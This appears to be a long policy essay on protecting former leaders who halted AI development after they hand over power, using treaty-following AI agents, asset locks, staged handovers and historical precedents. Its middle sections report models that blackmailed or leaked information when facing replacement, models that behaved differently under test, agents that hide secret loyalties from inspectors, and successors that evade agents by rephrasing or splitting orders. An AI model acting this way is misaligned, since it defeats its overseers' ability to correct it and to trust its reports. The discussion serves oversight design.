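The first gap in the draft is that it doesn't mention tax audits, which can end in confiscation. If the clause forbade all investigations, the former leaders could stop paying tax. So the agents have to ask whether the successor would have audited the person anyway. Suppose the tax office audits 2% of comparable taxpayers each year. In about one year in five, at least one of the twelve leaders would face an audit by chance, so a single audit is weak evidence of retaliation. Three or more in the same year would happen by chance about once in 650 years. But an agent handling one file can't see this pattern. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that in a team of agents, each may find its own step lawful although the combined result is not. Some agent or inspector would have to review all the files on protected parties together.

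The draft clause covers only acts before the handover, so it rightly allows a former leader to be prosecuted for a fraud committed three years later. But a vengeful successor could forge evidence of such a fraud, and an agent that only reads files might believe it. The successor could also create an offence that only the former leaders can commit, such as owning records of the halt. The clause should therefore allow prosecution only under laws that apply to everyone, and should require a court outside the successor's control to review the evidence soon after any arrest. The agents would then only have to check whether the court had given its approval, which is much easier than judging whether the evidence was genuine.

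Economic sanctions are harder to cover. If the successor quarrelled with the actor's home state over fishing rights and banned all trade in medicine and fuel with it, the agents would process the ban because the draft doesn't cover sanctions. Yet the ban could hurt more people than any trial. A clause that forbade every harmful measure would exempt the home state from tariffs that everyone else pays and let it break trade agreements without consequence. A narrower rule could forbid bans on essential goods that apply only to the home state, unless the tribunal finds that they respond to something the home state did after the handover. The successor could still set ordinary tariffs.

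In the last case, the company secretly rebuilds the weapons it gave up. The draft does not protect the company, because it rearmed after the handover. But a successor that wanted revenge could falsely accuse the company of rearming. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it had kept weapons of mass destruction, but it had not. The clause could let agents help with inspections and stop suspicious shipments at once, but require a finding by the tribunal before they take part in seizures or attacks, unless the company has already attacked someone. Leaders who had no part in the rearmament should keep their own protection, or one manager's secret project could send all of them to prison.

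### Agents that refuse and agents that police

AI agents that only refuse to take part in retaliation don't stop human officials, or AI systems outside the clause, from carrying it out. How much this matters depends on how many people the retaliation requires. A few dozen police officers can arrest twelve people with paper warrants. A war against the home state might be impossible without AI agents if the armed forces had come to rely on them. Refusal therefore protects a state better than it protects individuals. A successor could also prepare by keeping a police unit that uses no AI, or an AI system that predates the clause.

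Refusal still helps, because doing the work by hand makes revenge slow and expensive, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

Two additions would extend the protection without letting the agents use force. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any other agent that can't prove it follows the law. If the successor's agents did this, a system the clause doesn't cover couldn't get a former leader's address from the tax office. Agents could also report each refusal to the outside guarantors. A human official might leak an order to take revenge, but Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that AI henchmen rarely would. In the earlier model, reports that raised the chance of punishment from 0.3 to 0.5 would be enough to deter the successor. Each report should contain little more than the date and the provision concerned, because more detail would let the guarantors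 spy on every ministry.

Agents that prevent retaliation would need power over officials. To stop human officers from making an arrest, they would have to cancel the warrant, cut off the officers' radios or lock the prison gate. Agents with that power could block any arrest. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention that a treaty could oblige each state to run agents that check whether private agents on its territory comply with the treaty and enforce compliance, but they don't propose that agents police ministers. If agents could overrule a government whenever they found a breach, whoever decided what counted as a breach would hold power over that government. If the former actor decided this, the handover would be nominal. If nobody could change the agents' interpretation, the result would be lock-in. Agents that punished breaches, for example by seizing the successor's money, would raise the same problem.

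It seems better for AI agents to refuse to take part in retaliation and to report it, and for people to decide how to punish those responsible. This would make the former leaders less safe, since some of them might spend months in prison before anyone acted.

### Assets that lock themselves

People who decide on punishment can delay it indefinitely. Automatic degradation can avoid this delay. When a detector registers a breach, some of the successor's assets, such as a share of its AI chips, stop working unless somebody intervenes. The closest precedent is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran.

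In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which provided for an end to earlier UN sanctions. Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the negotiators had the Council vote on keeping the old sanctions lifted rather than on reimposing them. Any state that was party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep it. The old sanctions would return thirty days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes this as a unique mechanism that nobody can block. The right to use it would expire in October 2025.

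The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in 2020. Almost all the other Council members replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving, and the attempt failed. Iran went far beyond the deal's nuclear limits. On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired, France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback by notifying the Council. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed, as Mishra (2025) reported for UN News. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay. It also won four votes, with nine against and two abstentions (Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September without a fresh vote (Afghanistan International's *UN Sanctions On Iran Reimposed After Decade As Snapback Mechanism Takes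 Effect*, 2025).

Iran called the restored sanctions illegal, arguing that the American withdrawal had nullified the deal and that the Europeans could no longer invoke it. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that Russia and China refused to recognise the snapback and would continue to trade with Iran. China had told the Council that the American withdrawal left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance (UN Press), while a Russian diplomat called any revival of the old resolutions "null and void" (RFE/RL, 2025). The Europeans seem to have the stronger legal case, because Iran and the other remaining parties had gone on treating the deal as in force after 2018. But China's complaint is partly fair, since American sanctions had taken away much of what Iran was promised.

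The reversed vote worked, which is encouraging for a stabilizing actor. Iran's friends on the Council could not block the penalty because it took effect without a decision. Likewise, a successor would gain nothing by paralysing the tribunal if its assets locked by default. But a complaint was enough to trigger the penalty, and the Council never had to find that Iran had broken the deal. The former actor should not have the right to trigger a penalty this way, because it could then disable its successor's computers just by complaining. It would be safer to give that right to guarantors, though a guarantor about to lose it might use it early, as the Europeans arguably did.

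Governments that thought the snapback invalid could ignore it, and an analyst told RFE/RL that it would have no impact unless states enforced the sanctions. Nobody could ignore a lock on the chips, so automatic degradation would be a stronger deterrent than the snapback, but triggering it by mistake would be much worse. Suppose agents check a million instructions a year that concern protected parties, and the detector wrongly registers a breach once in 100,000 checks. The successor would lose assets by mistake about ten times a year, perhaps including computers that ran its hospitals. So a detected breach should start a countdown, like the snapback's thirty days, during which the tribunal can cancel the penalty. The lock should also be reversible and cover only assets that people can live without for a while.

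### How well models keep to written rules

AI systems are quickly getting better at legal reasoning. On LegalBench, a set of legal tasks for testing AI, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment at the 2025 Jessup competition, in which students argue an imaginary dispute between states. Judges who did not know that AI had written some of the briefs gave them average to superior marks, although they found the legal analysis weak. Most questions about a short clause with fourteen named parties should be easier than arguing a Jessup case.

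It is less certain that a model will obey a rule it can interpret. In tests that Maas and Olasunkanmi report, leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change in their goals, often despite direct commands not to. In other experiments, machines were far more likely than humans to help people who wanted to cheat. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2026, AI agents still sometimes do things their developers have not authorised. The tests often put models under artificial pressure, and nobody has yet trained a model to keep a non-retaliation clause, so this evidence shows that such a clause could fail but not how often it would.

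Even a low failure rate could be too high, because a successor can try again. If an agent wrongly accepted 1% of forbidden orders and the successor rephrased its order 300 times, the chance of at least one version getting through would be about 95%. Reporting each refusal would make it harder to do this unnoticed.

A successor could also deceive the agents. It could leave out the former leader's name and order the arrest of "the suspect at this address", or split the job among ten agents so that each part looks harmless. To detect this, agents would need a register of who the protected people are and where they live, which anyone who wanted to kill them could use to find them.

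A successor could also try to change how its agents interpret the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers how the parties have since applied the treaty. A successor could therefore commit small breaches over time that nobody protested against, and let its agents treat them as accepted practice. It could also flood the internet with false legal commentary for models to learn from. In 2025 researchers found that a pro-Russian network called Pravda was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots, and leading chatbots repeated false claims in at least a third of later tests. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that agents rely only on an authenticated record of the treaty and its application.

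Government lawyers usually look for a defensible reading that suits their client, and states will probably want agents that do the same. This would defeat a non-retaliation clause, because there is nearly always a defensible reading under which an arrest has nothing to do with the halt. The clause could instead require agents to predict how the tribunal would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss this approach for domestic courts and sensibly add that an agent must not count on bribing the judges, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon.

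More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields discussed such problems at the workshop on law-following AI, held in Cambridge in August 2025. They also considered the opposite danger, that agents might follow the law too strictly. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic rules, and legislators may never have meant some rules to apply in every case. Participants also asked whether an agent should follow a law's exact words or its purpose, and how developers should balance refusing too much against refusing too little. In a handover, agents that refused too much would make the former leaders nearly untouchable. The workshop reached no general agreement on these questions, but few participants disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials, which is a reason to build limits into the agents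 themselves.

### Inspecting agents and their replacements

With a treaty-following agent, inspectors do not need to watch everything a government does, but they have to examine the agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi list several methods. Inspectors could confirm that the model in a data centre is identical to an approved one. They could measure the data centre's electricity use to detect long calculations missing from its records. They could also connect every agent to a certified server that compares random samples of the agent's legal judgements with those of an independent agent. Each method covers only the systems inspectors know about. A successor could run unapproved agents in a hidden data centre or through a company it secretly controlled, although large data centres are hard to hide.

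An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted than it appears to be. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked models about unwritten rules of international law. The models described the correct method of finding such rules, but further questioning showed that they had not used it. An agent could similarly justify refusing or accepting an order with a plausible argument that had little to do with its actual reasons. Inspectors could still test whether its decisions were acceptable without knowing how it reached them, but an agent that behaved well only in tests, as one with a secret loyalty might, would pass.

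The rule could be lost each time the successor replaces its models, as easily through a training accident as through a deliberate plot. If the successor replaces its models once a year, and each replacement has a 99% chance of preserving the rule, the chance that the rule survives forty replacements is about 67% without inspectors to catch a failure.

Maas and Olasunkanmi consider requiring AI systems that help build new models to pass the treaty's rule on to those models. The systems would need so much access and authority that few states would agree, and a misaligned system could abuse them. Freezing the approved models would preserve the rule, but they would become obsolete, and the successor would soon have good reason to abandon them. Guarantors could instead test each new model before the successor uses it. Because this would let guarantors hold back the successor's technology, the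 treaty should set a deadline after which the successor may use an untested model, subject to later inspection.

### Who can change the clause

A non-retaliation clause that nobody can amend is credible, but it stays in force even if it turns out to block a policy its drafters never considered. If the successor can amend the clause alone, it is not credible, because a hostile majority would change the text and the AI agents would follow the new version.

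A supermajority that includes outside parties is a middle way. For example, an amendment could need two thirds of the successor's legislature and three of five outside states, in two votes a year apart. If the legislature and the outside states each have a 10% chance of reaching their threshold in any four-year term, and these chances are independent, the chance of removal is 1% per term, which the actor in the earlier model would barely accept. They may not be independent, since a dominant successor could put pressure on the outside states. A scandal about the halt could also turn everyone against the former actor at once, though an amendment might well be right in that case.

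The former actor should not have a veto over amendments, because it could trade its consent for favours on other subjects. It could have a right to be heard before each vote. A year between the votes would also give its leaders time to move to a safer country.

The amendment rule will not matter if the successor can retrain its agents. Preventing this would require chips that run only models with a valid digital signature, and a signing key split among several holders so that no single government could approve a changed model. This arrangement would have all the weaknesses of hardware-enabled guarantees.

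A tribunal's rulings can also change what a clause means in practice without amending it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge's ruling could alter the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and suggest a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. A tribunal for a handover could draw its panels from judges in many countries. The successor might also try to leave the tribunal without judges by blocking new appointments, as the United States did to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. If that happened, the agents should keep following the last valid rulings.

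The table applies the five questions to the main designs and the snapback, assuming that the amendment rule above covers the first three.

| Question | Agents that refuse and report | Agents that police | Automatic lock on chips | Snapback on Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Withhold AI labour from retaliation and alert guarantors | Stop officials and other AI systems | Disable part of the successor's computing power | Restore earlier UN sanctions |
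| Who triggers it? | The agent that receives the order | The policing agents | A detector, unless the tribunal cancels the penalty | Any remaining state party to the deal, by complaint |
| Any use but defence? | Hardly, if the clause is narrow | Yes, on any subject | Yes, if somebody can fake a breach | Yes, as leverage in negotiations |
| Who can revoke it? | The legislature with three outside states | The same on paper, but the agents might be able to resist | The legislature with three outside states | The Security Council, if no permanent member objected |
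| When does it end? | When replacement models no longer carry the rule | When somebody manages to switch the agents off | When the successor no longer needs the locked chips | October 2025 |

### Who builds the enforcing system

Right after a halt, the former actor may be the only party that can build advanced agents. It has a strong incentive to make the non-retaliation rule work, but the successor has good reason to distrust agents built by its predecessor. An agent that refuses to harm a list of former leaders already has a limited loyalty to them, and the successor would have to be sure that it had no secret loyalty as well.

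If the successor built the agents, it could leave a gap in the rule against retaliation, such as a phrase that makes an agent treat any order as lawful. The former leaders would discover the gap only when police came to arrest them. An outside state would be more neutral, but it could probably learn to build the agents only if the halt were relaxed.

Dividing the work would reduce these risks. The former actor could supply the basic models, and engineers from both sides could add the rule together, with full access to the training data. The outside states could build a separate, simpler program that reads each order and blocks forbidden ones. If the agent and the program each let through 1% of forbidden orders, and their mistakes were unrelated, one forbidden order in 10,000 would pass both. The successor that rephrased its order 300 times would then have about a 3% chance of succeeding,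 down from 95%. In practice the mistakes would be partly related, especially if the outside states used the former actor's models to help write their program. Two checks would also wrongly refuse more lawful orders than one, so the tribunal would have more refusals to review.

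## Staged handover, expiry dates and combined guarantees

Two overlapping checks on an AI agent let fewer forbidden orders through than one, and the same reasoning applies to whole guarantees. An actor can combine several protections, hand over power in stages while gaining protection as it does so, and agree that some protections will expire.

### Exchanging power for protection in small steps

In a staged exchange, the two sides trade power for protection in steps small enough that neither gains much by cheating on any one step. For example, the actor hands over a tenth of its chips, and the successor passes an immunity law. The actor then hands over another tenth, and the successor sends a deposit to outside custodians. If either side stops, the other has lost only what it gave up in the latest step.

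The method works because a cheat gives up the rest of the exchange. Suppose the chips are worth 60 to the successor, which would give up 40 by providing the protections it owes in return and lose 5 in reputation by breaking its word. If it received all the chips at once, it would save 40 by withholding the protections and lose only 5. With ten equal steps, it would save 4 by cheating at any step. Cheating at the first step would lose it 5 in reputation and a net gain of 2 from each of the nine remaining steps, or 23 in all. Cheating at the last step would lose it only the 5. Early steps can therefore be fairly large, but the saving from cheating at the last step has to be smaller than the damage to the cheat's reputation, because no future trade is left to lose.

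At each step of the handover, the successor can deliver only the things that enforce restraint, such as laws, deposits and foreign troops, and not the forty years of restraint itself. These have to be in place before the actor becomes vulnerable, which may happen suddenly. In the earlier calculation of military power, an actor whose units could each hold off three attackers was safe from everyone as long as it kept 25% of the world's power. Such an actor could go from 90% to 30% without much danger, but going from 26% to 24% would expose it. Smaller steps would not help, because one of them would still cross the 25% line. In practice nobody would know exactly where the line was, so the actor would probably stall well before reaching it.

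Some assets also cannot change hands in parts. Half of a model's weights or half of a secret key that controls other people's chips is useless, so the successor would gain nothing until the last part arrived. The two sides could give such an asset to a third party, which would release it once the successor had met its obligations, as Algeria's central bank did with Iran's money in 1981. That solves who goes first, but the actor could still have kept a copy of the weights. A copied key is less of a problem because its holders can cancel it and issue a new one.

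### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The nearest precedent for a monopolist offering to give up a decisive weapon comes from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces several American plans for sharing control of the bomb, most of them staged. In November 1945 the science administrator Vannevar Bush proposed that countries first share basic science, then gradually open their raw materials and plants to inspectors. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, drafted by a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, would have had a United Nations authority own all uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would have spread the plants across several countries so that none would have a great advantage if the authority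 collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman to represent the United States, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the text of his speech, Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), once a system of control and punishment was working effectively, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the new authority its technical knowledge. Baruch said that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it". He also demanded that no government, not even a permanent member of the Security Council, be able to veto punishment for a violation.

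Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time. The Security Council would oversee compliance and keep its veto.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take an irreversible step first. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan asked it to give up both at once. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the arrangement as a hidden American veto, because the United States would give up so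 little in the early stages that it could stop partway with almost no loss, while the Soviet Union could not take back the information it had revealed. The Soviet Union also feared that inspectors would find targets for a preventive attack, which some American generals favoured. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post that applies the episode to AI, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise".

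The Americans also had a fair objection to Gromyko's sequence. They had fewer than twenty bombs even in 1947 and were bringing their soldiers home, while a large Soviet army stayed in Europe. OSTI, the US Energy Department's research archive, gives this as the reason they would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. If they had scrapped their bombs in three months, they could not have known whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

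In theory, the two sides could have exchanged smaller steps, with the United States scrapping a few bombs for each Soviet region that inspectors surveyed. But the United States would have kept its factories and could have built more bombs, so the two sides would still have given up different kinds of things. Zaidi and Dafoe also report a more basic obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to what it saw as a mortal risk.

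Baruch's attack on the veto may have been a distraction. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. They were right that a vote could not restrain a country that could be punished only by war. The veto matters more for penalties short of war, such as the loss of a deposit held by custodians.

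On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's main proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

A better order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. But it argues that he may not have wanted an agreement at all, and it quotes Gromyko's later judgement that neither Stalin nor Truman would have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances,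 such as a near balance of power between the two countries, could have produced a deal.

The comparison with a stabilizing actor is weaker in two respects. The American nuclear monopoly was temporary, which gave Washington a reason to bargain while it lasted, whereas an actor that had stopped everyone else would have no such deadline. The Americans also wanted protection against other countries' future bombs, not against punishment for having used their own. A successor might be easier to inspect than the Soviet Union because it might have no secret weapons programme to hide, though a state that had been secretly defying the halt would have a programme to hide, much as Stalin did.

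### Sunset clauses in South Africa

A sunset clause ends a power or protection on a set date unless someone renews it. The best-known example in a transfer of power comes from South Africa, where talks between the white-minority government and the African National Congress (ANC) on ending apartheid had stalled by mid-1992. To break the deadlock, Joe Slovo proposed compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years after the first democratic election, along with protection for the jobs or pensions of existing officials (Slovo 1992, *Negotiations*, in the journal *African Communist*). Slovo was chairman of the South African Communist Party and a leading figure in the ANC, which made it harder for others in the movement to dismiss him as soft.

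Slovo told The Independent that most of these officials were racists because of their upbringing but were not political, and mainly worried about losing their pensions and job security. They could also have sabotaged the new government from inside. Critics in his own movement thought he was rewarding the wrong people, and one warned that leniency only emboldens repressive forces. In a reply abridged in Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa*, Slovo said he unconditionally rejected permanent power-sharing and had suggested only a temporary version.

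In November 1992 the ANC's executive adopted a strategy paper, *Negotiations* (1992), which accepted a temporary government of national unity while keeping majority rule as the goal. By February 1993 the two sides had agreed that this government would last five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Wise Compromise in South Africa* (1993) described the arrangement as possibly the only way to speed up the change to full democracy.

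Under South Africa's interim constitution, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a share of cabinet posts, and any party with 80 could name a deputy president. In April 1994 the National Party, which had ruled since 1948, won 82 seats. Its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela. In cabinet, the party could argue and obtain information but could not block the majority. The constitution also kept existing officials in their jobs and protected their pensions, though the government could reorganise departments.

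The National Party left the government in June 1996, three years early. The final constitution, adopted that May, contained no compulsory power-sharing after 1999, and de Klerk thought his party would do better in opposition. Instead, its vote fell to under 7% in 1999, and its remaining leaders later joined the ANC.

The feared reprisals did not follow. De Klerk lived in South Africa until his death in 2021 and never stood trial. Prosecutors charged a former defence minister, Magnus Malan, with murder in 1995, and a court acquitted him the next year. His party was still in the government when he was charged, so its cabinet seats had not prevented a prosecution, and there was no wave of new ones after it lost them.

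One explanation is that the most important protections had no end date. The final constitution protected property and individual rights, and changing those provisions required a two-thirds majority. In 1999 the ANC won 266 seats, one short. But in 2004 it won 279, and for the next five years it could have rewritten the bill of rights without another party's votes. It did not, which suggests a lack of motive mattered more than the legal barrier. The ANC had long been committed to a non-racial country. It also needed white people's skills, taxes and investment, and seizing property would have frightened off foreign lenders.

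In Zimbabwe, by contrast, the government seized white-owned farms ten years after its protection for landowners expired. By then it had lost a referendum and faced its first strong opposition party, so it had more to gain from handing out land.

A successor that needed the stabilizing actor's engineers to keep dangerous AI in check might show restraint, as South Africa's government did in 1994. It might stop needing them once it had advanced AI of its own, and would then lose an important reason for restraint. White South Africans also made up about an eighth of the population and could vote, which gave them an electoral weight that twelve retired executives would lack.

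### Whether a guarantee should have an end date

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues that the governance of any major new institution in the age of AGI should be explicitly temporary and lapse unless its members reauthorize it. His example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and the new terms took effect four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. By the same reasoning, a successor would be more willing to accept protections for the former actor if they expired, since a mistake would not be permanent.

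An end date may only postpone the former actor's fear. When the protection ends, the actor's enemies may be as angry as before, and it will have nothing left to bargain with. It can foresee this before it steps down.

Which argument is stronger depends on how fast the motive for revenge fades. If the chance of retaliation without protection is 8% in the first four-year term and halves in each later term, it adds up to about 15% over forty years. A guarantee that worked perfectly for twelve years and then expired would cut this to 2%. If the risk is instead 2% in every term, the total without protection is 18%, and the same guarantee cuts it only to 13%, still more than the 10% that the actor in the earlier model would accept. The actor would have no way to check in advance which pattern would hold. Anger at the halt might also grow if people came to believe that the danger had been exaggerated.

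AI treaties raise the same problem. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, distinguishes sunset clauses that simply let a law expire from those that let legislators renew it after a review. He warns that legislators sometimes win over opponents by promising a review, and a weak review then lets the temporary law become permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

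Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI development. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed, and companies can prepare for the day it ends. Progress in AI safety is a more accurate test but harder to judge. The absence of AI accidents can be manipulated, because anyone who wants to keep the limits could cause one. Finke recommends ending the agreement after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party facing extraordinary events could leave on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre.

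These terms would work badly for a guarantee. In Finke's scenario, every state keeps its own power and can walk away from a bad renewal, but an actor that had given up power under a five-year guarantee would have to negotiate the next one from a weak position. A condition such as "until nobody has threatened the former leaders for five years" would be no better, since the leaders could invent threats to extend the protection and their enemies could keep quiet until it lapsed.

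*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite approach and bans superintelligence with no end date. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The draft also bars members from reprisals against a state that has used necessary and proportionate force to stop someone else's dangerous project, and the treaty's council reviews each case. This is close to a permanent guarantee for a stabilizing actor that acts under the treaty, but a state that acted before the treaty existed would need a clause covering past actions.

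A sensible compromise is to give different protections different lifespans. The former actor's seats in government and any armed force it keeps should expire soon unless the successor renews them, because they can be used for more than defence. A bar on prosecuting retired people for the halt leaves them little power, so it can last for their lifetimes. For intermediate protections, such as a deposit of the successor's chips, whether they continue by default matters more than when they expire. If the deposit continues unless two thirds of the legislature and a majority of outside states vote to end it, a distracted or divided government will leave it in place.

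### How much several guarantees add up to

Suppose that twelve leaders rely on three protections against imprisonment at home. If a successor tries to imprison them at some point in forty years, an immunity law fails to stop it with probability 0.4, a deposit abroad with probability 0.5, and AI agents that refuse to help with probability 0.3. None of these is good enough alone for leaders who will accept a risk of only 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

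0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06

If the three protections fail independently, a successor that tries to overcome them would succeed 6% of the time, and the leaders would step down. But the failures may not be independent, because a party that wins an overwhelming majority could repeal the law, retrain the agents and frighten the custodians within a few months. In the worst case, all three protections would fail together 30% of the time, which is how often the agents fail. At that rate, the leaders would stay in power.

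A small amount of dependence between the protections is enough to change their decision. If there is a one-in-six chance that the protections are tied together, and otherwise they are independent, the total risk is 10%. Adding a fourth protection that fails half the time would cut the risk from 6% to 3% if the protections are independent, but would not reduce it if they are tied together. It is better to choose protections that fail for different reasons. For example, a legislature that repeals a law still cannot order foreign custodians to return a deposit, and if the custodians lost interest, that would not affect how the successor's agents behave.

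The calculation also assumes that the successor is certain to try. If only one successor in three would try, the worst case falls from 30% to 10%. Compensating the people whom the halt harmed might lower the risk more cheaply than another layer of enforcement.

The figures can be multiplied only if every protection covers the same harm. If only the deposit covers an arrest abroad, the leaders' protection against it fails half the time, however many other guarantees they have.

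### A package for a state

A state's handover could take four steps. Before each one, a particular protection would have to be working.

| Step | What the state gives up | What must already work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secrecy about its AI systems, which it opens to inspectors | A ratified treaty with a non-retaliation clause, and a tribunal with judges |
| 2 | Half its chips, some to custodians and the rest to the successor | Locks that let the custodians disable the chips but not use them |
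| 3 | Its long-range weapons and hacking tools | Guarantor forces that have trained together, and a short-range missile shield |
| 4 | Most of its remaining chips, and its keys to other countries' chips | AI agents in the successor's government that refuse to help with an attack |

Frazier calls this kind of condition a sunrise clause, under which an authority gets its powers only after showing that it can use them properly. The clause would protect the state, but the state could also use it to delay by insisting that the tribunal or the locks were still not ready. Outside inspectors should therefore decide when each protection works, and the state should have six months from then to take the corresponding step. Nobody could force a state with a complete advantage to meet the deadline, but missing it would at least show the public that the state was choosing to stay in power.

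The third step is the riskiest, because after it the state can no longer threaten anyone at a distance. In the fourth step, several outside states would issue new keys and cancel the old ones on the same day.

The protections would last for different lengths of time. Any seats the state held in the successor's government would expire after five years. The missile shield would have a twenty-year licence, renewable as long as the state admitted inspectors. The promise not to attack and the deposit of chips would have no end date.

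An attack on the state's territory would trigger the shield and oblige the guarantors to respond without waiting for a ruling. If the state were blockaded, the tribunal would have fourteen days to rule, after which any three of five custodians could disable the deposited chips. If the state turned inspectors away for thirty days, other countries would stop selling it chips, but the promise not to attack it would remain unless it had attacked someone first.

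The state's main difficulty is that it can accept very little risk. In the earlier model, an actor that would lose ten times as much as the leaders would accept only a 1% chance of retaliation. Three protections as reliable as those above would leave a 6% chance, even if they were independent. The state would need either a fourth protection that fails only one time in six, or confidence that at most one successor in six would ever try to attack it.

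### A package for a company's leaders

The leaders of a company could accept more risk, but they would have nothing like a missile shield, and foreign courts could reach them more easily. They would first tell the tribunal everything the company had done, including any hidden access to its systems. The home state and each country where the halt did damage would then pass laws protecting them, and the successor would send its deposit abroad. The company would start handing over its chips, in stages, only after these laws and the deposit were in place. It would hand over the model weights and keys last, through a third party, and the leaders would resign that day. They could not work on advanced AI for ten years.

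| Protection | What triggers it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for acts during the halt | A court, when a leader raises it as a defence | At the leader's death, or if the tribunal finds a hidden system that the leader knew about |
| A fund that pays claims, up to a fixed total | An application by someone the halt harmed | After twenty years |
| The successor's deposit of chips abroad | Three of five custodians, if a leader is still in prison thirty days after the tribunal orders a release | At the death of the last protected leader |
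| AI agents that refuse to help with an arrest | An arrest order that the tribunal has not approved | At the death of the last protected leader |
| A home in a country that will not extradite them | The leader's decision to move there | When the host changes its mind |

If the tribunal found a hidden system, only the leaders who knew about it would lose their immunity, so the other leaders would have a reason to report it. The money would have to be in the fund before the company gave up anything.

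Shareholders would fare worse than the leaders. The company would lose its most valuable assets, and compensating shareholders in full would leave them rich enough to influence the successor's politics. A fixed sum paid over ten years, with payments stopping if the company hid anything, would give them some reason to support the handover. They would probably still want more, and the leaders might have to overrule them.
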